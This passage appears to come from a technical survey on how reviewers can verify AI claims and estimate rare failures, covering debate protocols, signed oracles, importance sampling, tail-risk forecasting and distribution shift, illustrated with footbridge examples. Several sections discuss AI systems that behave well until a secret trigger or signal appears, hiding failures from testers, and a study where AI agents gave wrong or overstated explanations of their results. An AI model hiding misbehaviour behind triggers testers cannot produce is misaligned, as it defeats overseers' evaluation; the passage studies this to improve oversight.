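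If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough even when the verdict isn't robust. A standard calculation can turn a database into such a polynomial. That doesn't work for a person, because the verifier may need the polynomial's value at a point that doesn't correspond to any real question.

#### Signed answers and secret evidence

Sometimes a reviewer needs to check a claim without seeing the evidence for it. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the worker's medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) asks whether a reviewer can verify such a claim and learn nothing else. It proves that no protocol can do this for every computation that uses an oracle, even if the reviewer spends much longer on the check.

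Their argument applies, for example, to a company that claims to have a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests. A cheating company could pick a molecule at random and pretend that it had passed. Its messages would look exactly like those of an honest company with that molecule. The buyer can tell the two apart only by asking the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its secret structure. The proof treats test results as independent random bits, so it doesn't rule out privacy in every real case. Debate doesn't solve the problem either. If both AIs know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues prove a similar impossibility.

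Having the oracle sign its answers gets around this. A physician or laboratory attaches a digital signature to each question and its answer, which anyone can verify but nobody else can forge. Checking a signature is ordinary arithmetic, so the AI can include it in a formal proof. With standard cryptography, the reviewer can then check any such claim quickly without learning anything about the evidence. The reviewer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private, and the signer sees every question.

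This approach saves time for the reviewer but not for the physician who signs the judgements. If the AI's verdict uses 1,000 medical judgements, the physician still has to make and sign all of them.

| Protocol | What the reviewer relies on | What people answer | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification | Independently drawn cases | The correct label for each case | Varies, about √d for d cut-offs |
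| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest AI on the correct side | Whether a disputed step is right | One if answers are fixed, more if people disagree |
| Refereed learning | One honest AI out of two | The truth about one disputed case | At most one |
| Single-AI protocol for robust verdicts | A verdict that survives a share ε of wrong answers | Random questions from the AI's record | About 1/ε, times a constant |
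| Zero-knowledge oversight | An honest signer | Every question behind the verdict | All of them, but none by the reviewer |

### If human judgement is noisy and informal

The simplest debate protocol treats each human answer as a fixed bit, but people disagree, change their minds and judge things that nobody has defined formally.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the reasoning can be in ordinary language as long as people can judge each step. To allow for disagreement, they treat an answer as what a randomly chosen person would say. In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a flaw in its methods. If the other AI disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

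This works only if small errors in the shares can't change the final outcome much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If K is 1, shifting every share by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final verdict by at most about one point. K is low when the verdict depends on an average of many answers, and very high when it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single mistake reverses the result.

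The number of human judgements no longer depends on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. It must detect errors as small as a sixth of a percentage point in the AI's stated share, and even an ordinary survey would need about 360,000 ratings to be that precise with 95% confidence. The side with the correct answer is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, and raising that to 95% takes a majority vote over about 65 debates. The paper's computer-checked version uses different constants, so these figures are a rough guide to how many ratings and debates the guarantee requires, not a recommended survey size.

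Chen and colleagues use the objection to argue for their assumption. They write that because people make mistakes, a verdict that a few wrong answers could reverse would not mean much anyway. They suggest making verdicts more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That is a good reply for claims about what is mostly true, but not for claims that allow no exceptions. Both papers use the example of a long contract in which every passage must be correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and a majority of raters must approve each one. Changing just over half of the answers about one passage reverses the verdict. That is about one in 2,000 of all the answers, however many people rate each passage. With ε at 1/2,000, a random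 check would take about 6,000 human answers, six times as many as if one person checked each passage once.

Neither reply deals with mistakes that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to run a debate when human answers are wrong on some questions. Their protocol requires the honest AI to predict what raters will say, not what is true. If most engineers overlook hairline cracks, an AI that correctly predicts their approval of a cracked bridge will win the debate.

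## Sampling rare cases that carry most of the harm

A spot-check of the footbridges can miss the designs that matter most, even if every test passes. The 1,000 windy-site designs are only 0.1% of the list. If all of them would collapse and every other design is sound, the concept still passes all 299 random tests 74% of the time.

A few more tests won't fix this. Ten times as many draws would include only about three windy-site designs on average, and picking 299 of them would take about 299,000 draws.

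### A low error rate can go with a large loss

Suppose, as before, that a collapse at a windy site does 1,000 times as much harm as one elsewhere, and count an ordinary collapse as one unit of harm. If 10,000 ordinary designs in a catalogue would collapse, the error rate is 1% and the total harm is 10,000 units. If instead only the 1,000 windy-site designs would collapse, the error rate falls to 0.1%, but the total harm rises a hundredfold to a million units.

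Write hᵢ for the harm that a collapse of design i would do. Then

average harm = p₁h₁f₁ + p₂h₂f₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀₀₀₀h₁₀₀₀₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀₀₀₀.

The error rate is the same sum without the h's. If no collapse can do more harm than some cap H, the average harm is at most the error rate times H. For example, if no footbridge holds more than 200 people, 299 clean tests only limit the average to about two deaths per design. Lowering the limit to one death per 10,000 designs would take about six million clean tests, which is more than it would take to test the whole catalogue.

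Without a cap on the size of a loss, random sampling can't give a guaranteed upper limit on the average loss, as Bahadur and Savage proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). Suppose a method calculates an upper limit from 299 observed losses, and the limit is supposed to be right at least 95% of the time whatever the losses are. Suppose also that it reports a limit of 10 units when all 299 losses are zero. Now take a catalogue in which one design in a million would do 20 million units of harm and the rest would do none. The average loss is 20 units, but 299 random draws miss the harmful design 99.97% of the time, and the method then reports a limit of 10, which is too low.

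Reporting a higher limit doesn't help, because the one bad design could do even more harm. A larger sample doesn't help either, unless it covers the whole population, because the bad design could be rarer and proportionally more harmful.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the theorem for quantities that can be arbitrarily large in both directions. If a method's interval contains the true average at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite average, it must also contain any other number at least 95% of the time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through the original proof with nonnegative losses in mind. The theorem still holds if the reviewer uses the results so far to decide when to stop sampling. Estimating the variance of the losses doesn't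 help either, because no sample can put an upper limit on it.

Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, describe the usual way out, which is to know beforehand that every loss lies in a fixed range. If losses run from 0 to H, a one-sided version of the formula they give, due to Hoeffding, puts the average loss at no more than

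observed average + H√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

After 299 tests without a loss, Hoeffding's formula gives 7.1% of H. Multiplying H by the limit on the error rate gives a tighter 1.0% of H, so Hoeffding's formula is worth using only when the tests turn up losses of various sizes. For both methods, the cap has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as how many people fit on a bridge, rather than from the largest loss in the sample.

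### Testing the dangerous group separately

If the reviewer knows which 1,000 designs are for windy sites, the simplest remedy is to draw a second sample from those alone. If the reviewer tests 258 of them and none collapses, they can rule out, at δ = 5%, that ten or more of the 1,000 are weak.

The two samples together take 557 tests. After the first sample, the catalogue could still contain 1,000 weak windy-site designs and nearly 9,000 weak ordinary ones, for a total harm of just over a million units. After the second sample, it could contain at most nine weak windy-site designs, and the limit on total harm falls to about 19,000 units. Each sample's limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

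If the concept must pass both samples, the reviewer can use the full δ of 5% for each. A concept that is bad overall has at most a 5% chance of passing the first sample, and one that is bad for windy sites has at most a 5% chance of passing the second. But a good concept with a few errors is more likely to be rejected, because it can fail on either sample.

To use this method, the reviewer needs to know which group is dangerous and be able to list its members. The reviewer can do this without understanding "braced", because the harm depends on where a bridge stands and who uses it. However, more groups require more tests, and twenty groups of 1,000 designs each would take 5,160. The reviewer may also miss a dangerous group, for example by listing windy sites, soft ground and heavy snow but leaving out earthquakes.

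### Drawing the harmful cases more often

Importance sampling uses a single sample but draws some cases more often than their share of the population, then corrects for this in the calculation. If design i has probability pᵢ in the original draw distribution and qᵢ in the new one, each result gets the weight

wᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ,

and the estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the failed designs divided by the number of tests.

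Suppose the reviewer flips a coin before each draw, as in the earlier example, and picks a windy-site design on heads and one of the others on tails. Each windy-site design is then drawn 500 times as often as it would be if all designs had an equal chance, so its weight is 1/500, or 0.002. The other designs are drawn about half as often as they would be with equal chances, so their weight is 1.998. If 300 draws include 150 windy-site designs, and 15 of those collapse but no other designs do, the estimated error rate is 15 × 0.002/300, or 0.01%. If 100 windy-site designs are actually weak, this estimate is typically off by about a quarter. An ordinary random sample would need about 158,000 tests to be as precise.

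The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the reviewer guesses wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the reviewer draws windy-site designs 99.9% of the time, but they are all sound and 10,000 of the ordinary designs are weak. The true error rate is 1%, and each ordinary design has a weight of 999. In 300 draws, the reviewer has a 0.3% chance of finding a weak design, so the estimate is nearly always zero. If the reviewer finds one, the estimate jumps to 999/300, or 333%. The estimates average out to the correct 1%, but no single estimate is close to it.

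The variance of the estimate shows where the trouble comes from. It is

(p₁²f₁/q₁ + p₂²f₂/q₂ + … − error rate²)/n,

which becomes very large if any false prediction has a much smaller chance of selection in the new distribution than in the original one. A simple safeguard is to make half the draws from the original distribution, which keeps every weight at 2 or less. Ray and Thakkar, in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), note that bounded weights also allow a guaranteed margin of error. A cap on the weights does the same job here as a cap on losses.

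A reviewer who wants to limit harm can instead draw by the harm weights described earlier, which here means picking a windy-site design almost exactly half the time. If 299 draws turn up no weak designs, the reviewer can be 95% confident that weak designs account for less than about 20,000 units of harm, or 1% of the harm that would result if every design collapsed. This limit is close to the one from the two separate samples and takes 258 fewer tests. But the limit on the number of weak ordinary designs doubles to about 20,000, and the reviewer will hardly ever draw a design whose harm they have badly underestimated.

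### Kinds of case that haven't come up yet

Separate samples and importance sampling both depend on knowing where to look. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, helps when the reviewer doesn't. It estimates how much of the population belongs to kinds that the sample has missed:

share of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of draws.

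Suppose an engineer sorts the 299 tested footbridges by type, such as arch, truss or suspension bridge, and finds that six types appear only once. The estimated share of designs that belong to untested types is 6/299, or about 2%, which is around 20,000 of the million designs.

This works because any of the 299 designs can stand in for the next one drawn, with the other 298 as the sample. Six of the 299 are the only ones of their type, so a randomly chosen design has a 6 in 299 chance of being a type not found among the others. The next design drawn should have about the same chance of being a new type.

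With only six such types, the estimate is rough, and a true share of 1% or 4% wouldn't be surprising. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the designs. It is 100% if each of the 299 designs counts as its own type, because all of them are then new, and probably zero if there are only two types. The engineer should define the types before the draw and choose ones whose members are likely to fail for similar reasons.

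The estimate measures how much remains untested, not how much will fail, since an unseen type isn't necessarily weak. It is also zero whenever no type appears exactly once, even though the sample could easily have missed a type as rare as the windy-site designs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test by measuring how close each test query came to causing one.

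A language model can answer the same query in different ways. A query that it nearly always refuses may still draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a chance that Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the logarithm of how rare such a score is on the other axis.
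4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the line gives p = 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and p = 1% for the worst in 1,000. These are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the size of the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, p is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

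Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an AI to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

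Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key word. In that test, the method predicted whether at least one query would draw such an answer more than half the time, and its predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the rare failures continue the trend in the ten highest scores. The second assumption could easily fail for footbridges. Suppose the reviewer records how much load each bridge could bear and extrapolates from the ten weakest. If those ten are all ordinary designs with thin beams, the extrapolation won't account for windy-site designs that sway until they break apart. Likewise, an AI that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase may show no near misses on queries without that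 phrase. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets of queries up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, one in ten of those leads to a very long answer, and one in ten of those leads to an enormous one, then an enormous answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Their method, RARETRAP, estimates each step separately:

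1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer below the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the group reaches the target length.

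The probability estimate is 0.1 for each completed stage, multiplied together, times the share of the last group that reaches the target. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found only one or two such answers.

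Eshra and colleagues applied the method to two commercial models and ten with downloadable weights to look for excessively long answers and, in the downloadable models, endless repetition. They also sampled directly in four cases, and RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

A random procedure generated each prompt by joining 40 tokens, so the results don't estimate how often real users would see such answers. Changing the procedure changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

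RARETRAP also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure. Length is one such measure, and a footbridge's sag under load might be another. But if a model behaves perfectly until a trigger appears, none of the earlier prompts is closer to failure than the others, so the method has no rise in severity to follow.

### Estimating failures from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, hopes to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when 20 features inside a model are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No realistic sample would reveal such an event, but someone who had found the 20 features could calculate its probability.

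Very unlikely behavior matters because a change in the inputs can make it much more likely. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the group's work, Hilton (2025) imagines an AI that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they could write a template with the president's name and other details filled in at random, so that a tiny fraction of the resulting papers would convince the AI. A method that detected this tiny probability could help developers train the bad behavior away.

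In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried the idea on small language models with one to four layers. They fed the models random text and estimated how often a model would rank a given token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method was limited to the computing time of about 100,000 model runs, while the researchers used around a billion runs to determine the true probabilities.

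The best method based on the models' internals splits the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the runs did. This method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that its estimates can be biased, because recombining the parts assumes they vary independently, while the method ensures only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated.

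#### Criticism from a former researcher

In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former researcher at the center doubts that the approach will work. One objection is that the model may not contain the necessary information. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic when a prompt is at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on what people write, and researchers can't learn that by studying the model.

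The center answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. An AI waiting for a chance to do harm must have some way of recognizing that chance, and even a very rough estimate could distinguish this AI from a harmless one. The essay's author calls the position reasonable but, after a year at the center, still couldn't explain what it means for a model to "know" such a probability in the relevant sense.

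Another objection is that a scheming AI could wait for a signal that testers can't include in any distribution, such as the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody can yet factor. Any test distribution would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to train against. According to the essay, the center accepts the problem and has no proposed solution.

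The Alignment Research Center has since made progress on simpler networks. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, and is more efficient than sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights. The center doesn't yet have a nontrivial example in which it fully understands how to use that structure, and it has done little work on realistic inputs. For now, a reviewer who needs a numerical estimate is better off using importance sampling.

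### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

If a proof covers most of the population, the reviewer can use every test on what remains. Ray and Thakkar calculate how much this reduces testing for a computer program that must fail at most once in a billion runs. Sampling alone requires about three billion runs without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

Now suppose a proof shows that the program never fails outside a region that receives a share w of the inputs. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate inside the region. To keep the overall rate below τ, the reviewer only has to show that the rate inside is below τ/w, which takes about

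3w/τ

clean runs, all within the region. This is w times the original number.

| Share of inputs left unproved (w) | Clean runs needed for one failure in a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a solver can prove that a safety monitor always gives the right answer for inputs below 50. For larger inputs, the monitor's answer depends on a condition that the solver can't analyze, but only about one input in 176 is that large. Their tool, DiSE, therefore samples only from the larger inputs, which makes each run 176 times as informative as a run on a random input. It decides as it goes whether to attempt another proof or run more samples.

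In a test where about 0.7% of inputs met the condition of interest, DiSE needed around 520 runs to decide whether the true rate was above or below a given threshold. When the threshold was close to the true rate, ordinary sampling couldn't decide within 200,000 runs. Across 126 small programs, DiSE found the exact rate for 59 and ordinary sampling for none, but ordinary sampling had the smaller typical margin of error, 0.05 percentage points against 0.3. Proofs like DiSE's help most when failures are rare and confined to a small region.

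The calculation assumes the reviewer knows exactly how often each input occurs. If w is ten times as large as the reviewer thinks, so is the limit on the failure rate. The reviewer must also be able to draw cases directly from the region, because waiting for random inputs to land there would take as much work as the method saves.

Both conditions hold for the footbridge list. Suppose an engineer can prove from ordinary mechanics that the 999,000 designs for sheltered sites will survive the load test, but can't prove this for the windy-site designs. If 258 randomly chosen windy-site designs all pass the test, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the million designs would collapse. Without the proof, reaching the same confidence would take about 259,000 tests. If the proof assumes perfect welds, though, the reviewer should still load-test some of the sheltered designs.

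## Cases the sample never reaches

Every limit so far applies only to the population the reviewer sampled, with the weights the reviewer chose. Builders may use the same designs in different proportions, or use designs that were never on the list. Suppose again that only the 1,000 windy-site designs would collapse, which gives an error rate of 0.1% when every design is equally likely to be drawn. If 30% of the bridges builders put up are at windy sites, 30% of their bridges will collapse.

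### How much the error rate can rise in use

Write uᵢ for the share of new bridges that follow design i. The error rate in use is the usual sum, with these shares in place of the draw probabilities:

error rate in use = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + u₁₀₀₀₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀₀₀₀.

Each term is uᵢ/pᵢ times as large as the matching term in the sampled error rate. If R is the largest of these ratios, no term grows by more than a factor of R, so

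error rate in use ≤ R × sampled error rate.

If the 30% is spread evenly over the windy-site designs, each design accounts for 0.03% of new bridges but only one in a million draws, so R is 300. The rule gives 300 × 0.1%, or 30%. The actual rate is also 30%, because all the failures are among the designs with the largest ratio.

To keep the error rate in use below 1% by this rule, the reviewer would have to rule out a sampled error rate of one in 30,000, which takes about 90,000 tests without an error. Drawing designs by expected use makes every ratio 1, and 299 such tests are enough. But the forecast of use could easily be wrong, because builders may choose designs for the same feature that makes them weak. Suppose 10,000 designs are weak because they use the least steel, which also makes them the cheapest. If builders buy only those designs, an error rate of 1% in the sample becomes 100%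 in use. The review can also change what gets built, because builders who trust the term "braced" may put such bridges in places where they would once have hired an engineer.

The rule gives no limit for a case the reviewer can't draw, because pᵢ is zero. If the catalogue contains no floating footbridges, tests drawn from it can't show directly whether a floating one will survive, however many the reviewer runs.

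*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a rule that still works in this situation because it adds instead of multiplying. The rule adds up the increase in share of every case that is more common in use than in the draw. The error rate in use can exceed the sampled one by at most this total. If 5% of new bridges float and the rest follow the draw distribution, the total is 5 percentage points. After 299 clean tests, the limit on the error rate is 1% for the catalogue and 6% in use. More tests can lower the 1% but not the 5 points added for floating bridges, since all of those might collapse.

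### Two models that pass the same tests

Srivastava also proves a lower limit on how wrong a reviewer's estimate can be. The proof compares a safe AI model with one that gives the same answers except on one kind of input, where it does harm. If the test inputs include none of that kind, both models give the same answers to all of them, and no analysis of the answers can show which model the reviewer has. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, although a customer in a snowy region drives through it on nearly every trip.

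The argument also works for two footbridge catalogues. Every design in the first is sound, so its error rate in use is 0%. In the second, the windy-site designs all collapse, and the error rate in use is 30%. A random sample of 299 contains no windy-site design 74% of the time, and the reviewer must then give the same estimate for both catalogues. An estimate of 0%, for example, is right for the first and 30 points too low for the second. The two errors add up to at least 30 points whatever the estimate, so they average at least 15. Because 74% of samples contain no windy-site design, the average error across all samples and both catalogues is at least 11 points.

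Srivastava's general formula gives half as much, because its proof counts an error only when the estimate is closer to the wrong answer:

expected error ≥ (uL/4)(1 − s)ⁿ.

Here s is the share of draws that land on the harmful kind of case, u is the share of cases in use that are of that kind, and n is the number of draws. L is the extra loss on such a case, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the footbridges, with s = 0.1%, u = 30%, L = 1 and n = 299, the formula gives 5.6 points. If the catalogue contains no windy-site designs, s is zero and the formula gives 7.5 points whatever n is. Every method of estimation has an expected error at least this large for one of the two models.

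The bound describes a worst case, and Srivastava doesn't suggest that typical models behave like the harmful one. The bound also assumes that the reviewer learns only from random draws, but an engineer who suspects that wind matters can test windy-site designs directly.

Using earlier results to choose new cases doesn't always help. Srivastava considers harmful cases scattered so thoroughly that each new case has the same chance s of being harmful, however the tester picks it. But on average the harmful share in use is also s, so users would rarely meet such cases either. A large gap between testing and use arises only when something makes harmful cases more common in use, as climate does for the car. Someone can also hide failures by making them depend on a signal that testers can't produce.

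### 906 million passes before the first failure

A very long run of successes can end just outside the range that anyone has checked. Counting repeats, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and 1 has none. From 1 to 10, five numbers have an even count of prime factors and five have an odd count. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 to any endpoint of 2 or more, those with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count.

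Humphries (2011), in *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, recounts that the numerical evidence behind the conjecture went up to 1,500, that Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and that Tanaka later showed that the first exception is 906,150,257.

All 906,150,255 earlier cases hold, so a random sample of them would never contain a failure, whatever its size. The rule of succession, which gave the next footbridge a 300/301 chance of surviving after 299 survivals, would give the next number a 1 in 906,150,257 chance of failing, but that number does fail. The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same draw as the others, which isn't true of the next larger number.

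Mathematicians had theoretical reasons to doubt the conjecture before anyone had a counterexample. Ingham showed that it would imply an exact relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, of a kind they thought very unlikely.

Without theory, a long run of successes can settle little, as two related sums show. Each sum adds a term for every whole number n in order, with a plus sign if n has an even number of prime factors and a minus sign if it has an odd number. The term is 1 divided by the fourth root of n in the first sum and 1 divided by the square root of n in the second. When Humphries wrote, others had calculated both sums up to a trillion. In that range, the first was negative from 11 onwards and the second was never positive from 17 onwards. Mathematicians expected the first to change sign infinitely often, but conjectured that the second would never be positive again.

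### Emeralds that are "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that miners will dig up after that date.

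The same trick works for footbridges. One claim is that braced designs survive. Another is that braced designs survive if they are in the catalogue and collapse if they aren't. The 299 tests fit both claims, and so would a million tests covering the whole catalogue. Hardly anyone would believe the second claim, but the reason for rejecting it can't come from the test results.

Goodman's answer was that people have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue" that way. That gives little support to a concept an AI has just coined, because it has no such history either. Goodman also showed that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't set it apart from "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". And a reviewer who can't follow the definition of "braced" couldn't spot a suspicious clause in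 it anyway.

Such a clause could end up in the definition by accident. If every design in the catalogue specifies steel from the same mill, an AI could fit a definition that works only for that steel, and neither the AI nor the reviewer would notice until a builder switched suppliers.

### Testing the explanation somewhere else

One way to look for such failures is to ask why the concept works and then test what the explanation implies under different conditions. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied how well AI agents' explanations hold up under such tests, using 28 runs of a physics task. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find a quantity that distinguishes electrons passing it from muons, their heavier relatives.

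A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light in a sharp cone, so its first photons arrive close together. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure for telling them apart is therefore the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. This share is about twice as large for muons as for electrons when the particle passes 10 or 20 meters from the detector. At 25 meters, only about four photons arrive per event, and the 50 events in a run are too few to show a clear difference.

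Each agent received one of four sets of instructions. Some got only the open question. Others had to work through five steps, including a section called "What could be wrong". A third group got the formula for the good measure, and a fourth got background information that was partly false. Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs with each set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did one each. In seven of the 28 runs, the agent's result held up on the data it offered as evidence, but its explanation was wrong or overstated.

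| Instructions | Wrong explanations, Claude | Wrong explanations, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps with self-criticism | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

None of Claude's five open-question runs chose the good measure as its main one, while all five runs given the formula used it correctly. The self-criticism steps may have helped Claude, but they didn't stop either Gemini model from giving a wrong explanation.

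#### A measure that faded with distance

The agents in all three open-question cases made the same mistake. Each calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's own time range. This share seemed to separate electrons from muons well at 10 meters, where it averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but it averaged 0.51 for both at 25 meters.

The difference at 10 meters came from the number of photons. An electron event typically produced about eight times as many as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. These stretched the time range, which put most of the other photons in its first quarter. At 25 meters both particles produced about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared. The agents had explained the difference by saying that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start. But in the same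 data, the share of photons arriving within one nanosecond of the first was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

A random spot-check of events at 10 meters would have supported this measure. The agents noticed that it faded with distance and correctly limited their claims to the range where it worked, but their explanation of why it worked was wrong.

#### The regime-shift test

In the other four cases, the agent stated a general rule that its own results contradicted. One Gemini run predicted that electron light would be more spread out than muon light at every distance. This was true at 10 meters, but the muon light was more spread out at 20 and 25 meters. The Claude run given partly false background correctly rejected the false part, then said that muon light has a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table listed 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 meters, hardly more than the 6.52 for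 electrons.

Eulig proposes a test for such cases:

1. Write down the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Derive a prediction from it for a nearby setting that the agent didn't use to support the explanation, such as "muons will have the larger spread at 10 meters".
3. Look up the result for that setting, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone relies on it.

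This test flags all four cases, and the data it needed were already available in each. It doesn't flag the three open-question cases, because those agents had limited their claims. Eulig caught those three by calculating the one-nanosecond measure, which reviewers can do only if they already know the right measure.

Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. The study covers one simulation, Eulig alone classified the runs, and all three models are now old. It shows that the failure happens but doesn't measure how often. A wrong explanation can also pass the test by predicting correctly in every setting tried.

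A reviewer who can't follow an explanation of "braced" can still use the test by choosing a new setting and asking the AI what will happen there. For example, the reviewer could ask how far ten braced designs for floating bridges will sag under load. The reviewer should choose the setting, because the AI might pick one where its concept works. Ten correct predictions would be encouraging, but they would bound the error rate for floating bridges in general only if the reviewer drew the designs at random from a list of floating bridges.

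### Sampling during use

Another remedy is to keep sampling cases after people start relying on the concept. If an inspector load-tests a random 1% of new bridges before they open, the sample comes from the bridges that builders actually build. Bridges at windy sites then make up about 30% of the sample, without anyone having to forecast that share. An AI that can tell the trial is over gains nothing from knowing it, as long as it can't predict or influence which bridges the inspector will test.

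The inspector still needs time to notice a change. Suppose a weak bridge gives no sign of trouble unless the inspector tests it. If each new bridge has a chance c of being tested, the average number of weak bridges that open before the inspector finds the first one is

(1 − c)/c.

With c = 1%, an average of 99 weak bridges open before the inspector finds one, and there is a 5% chance that at least 299 do. This average doesn't depend on the failure rate. If 30% of new bridges are weak, the inspector finds the first weak one after about 333 bridges on average, and if 0.1% are weak, after about 100,000, but the average number of weak bridges opened is 99 in both cases. Testing half of all new bridges would reduce it to one. Testing every bridge of a new kind and sampling the familiar kinds would take fewer tests.

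Sampling during use is therefore a good way to notice that the error rate has risen, but it comes too late if the first undetected failure is a disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same point about AI agents that learn by trial and error. Any action the agent hasn't tried could be disastrous, so trying it to find out is too dangerous. The paper instead gives the agent a mentor to ask, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. For footbridges, the AI could refer an unfamiliar design to an engineer before anyone builds it.

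### Keeping to the sampled range

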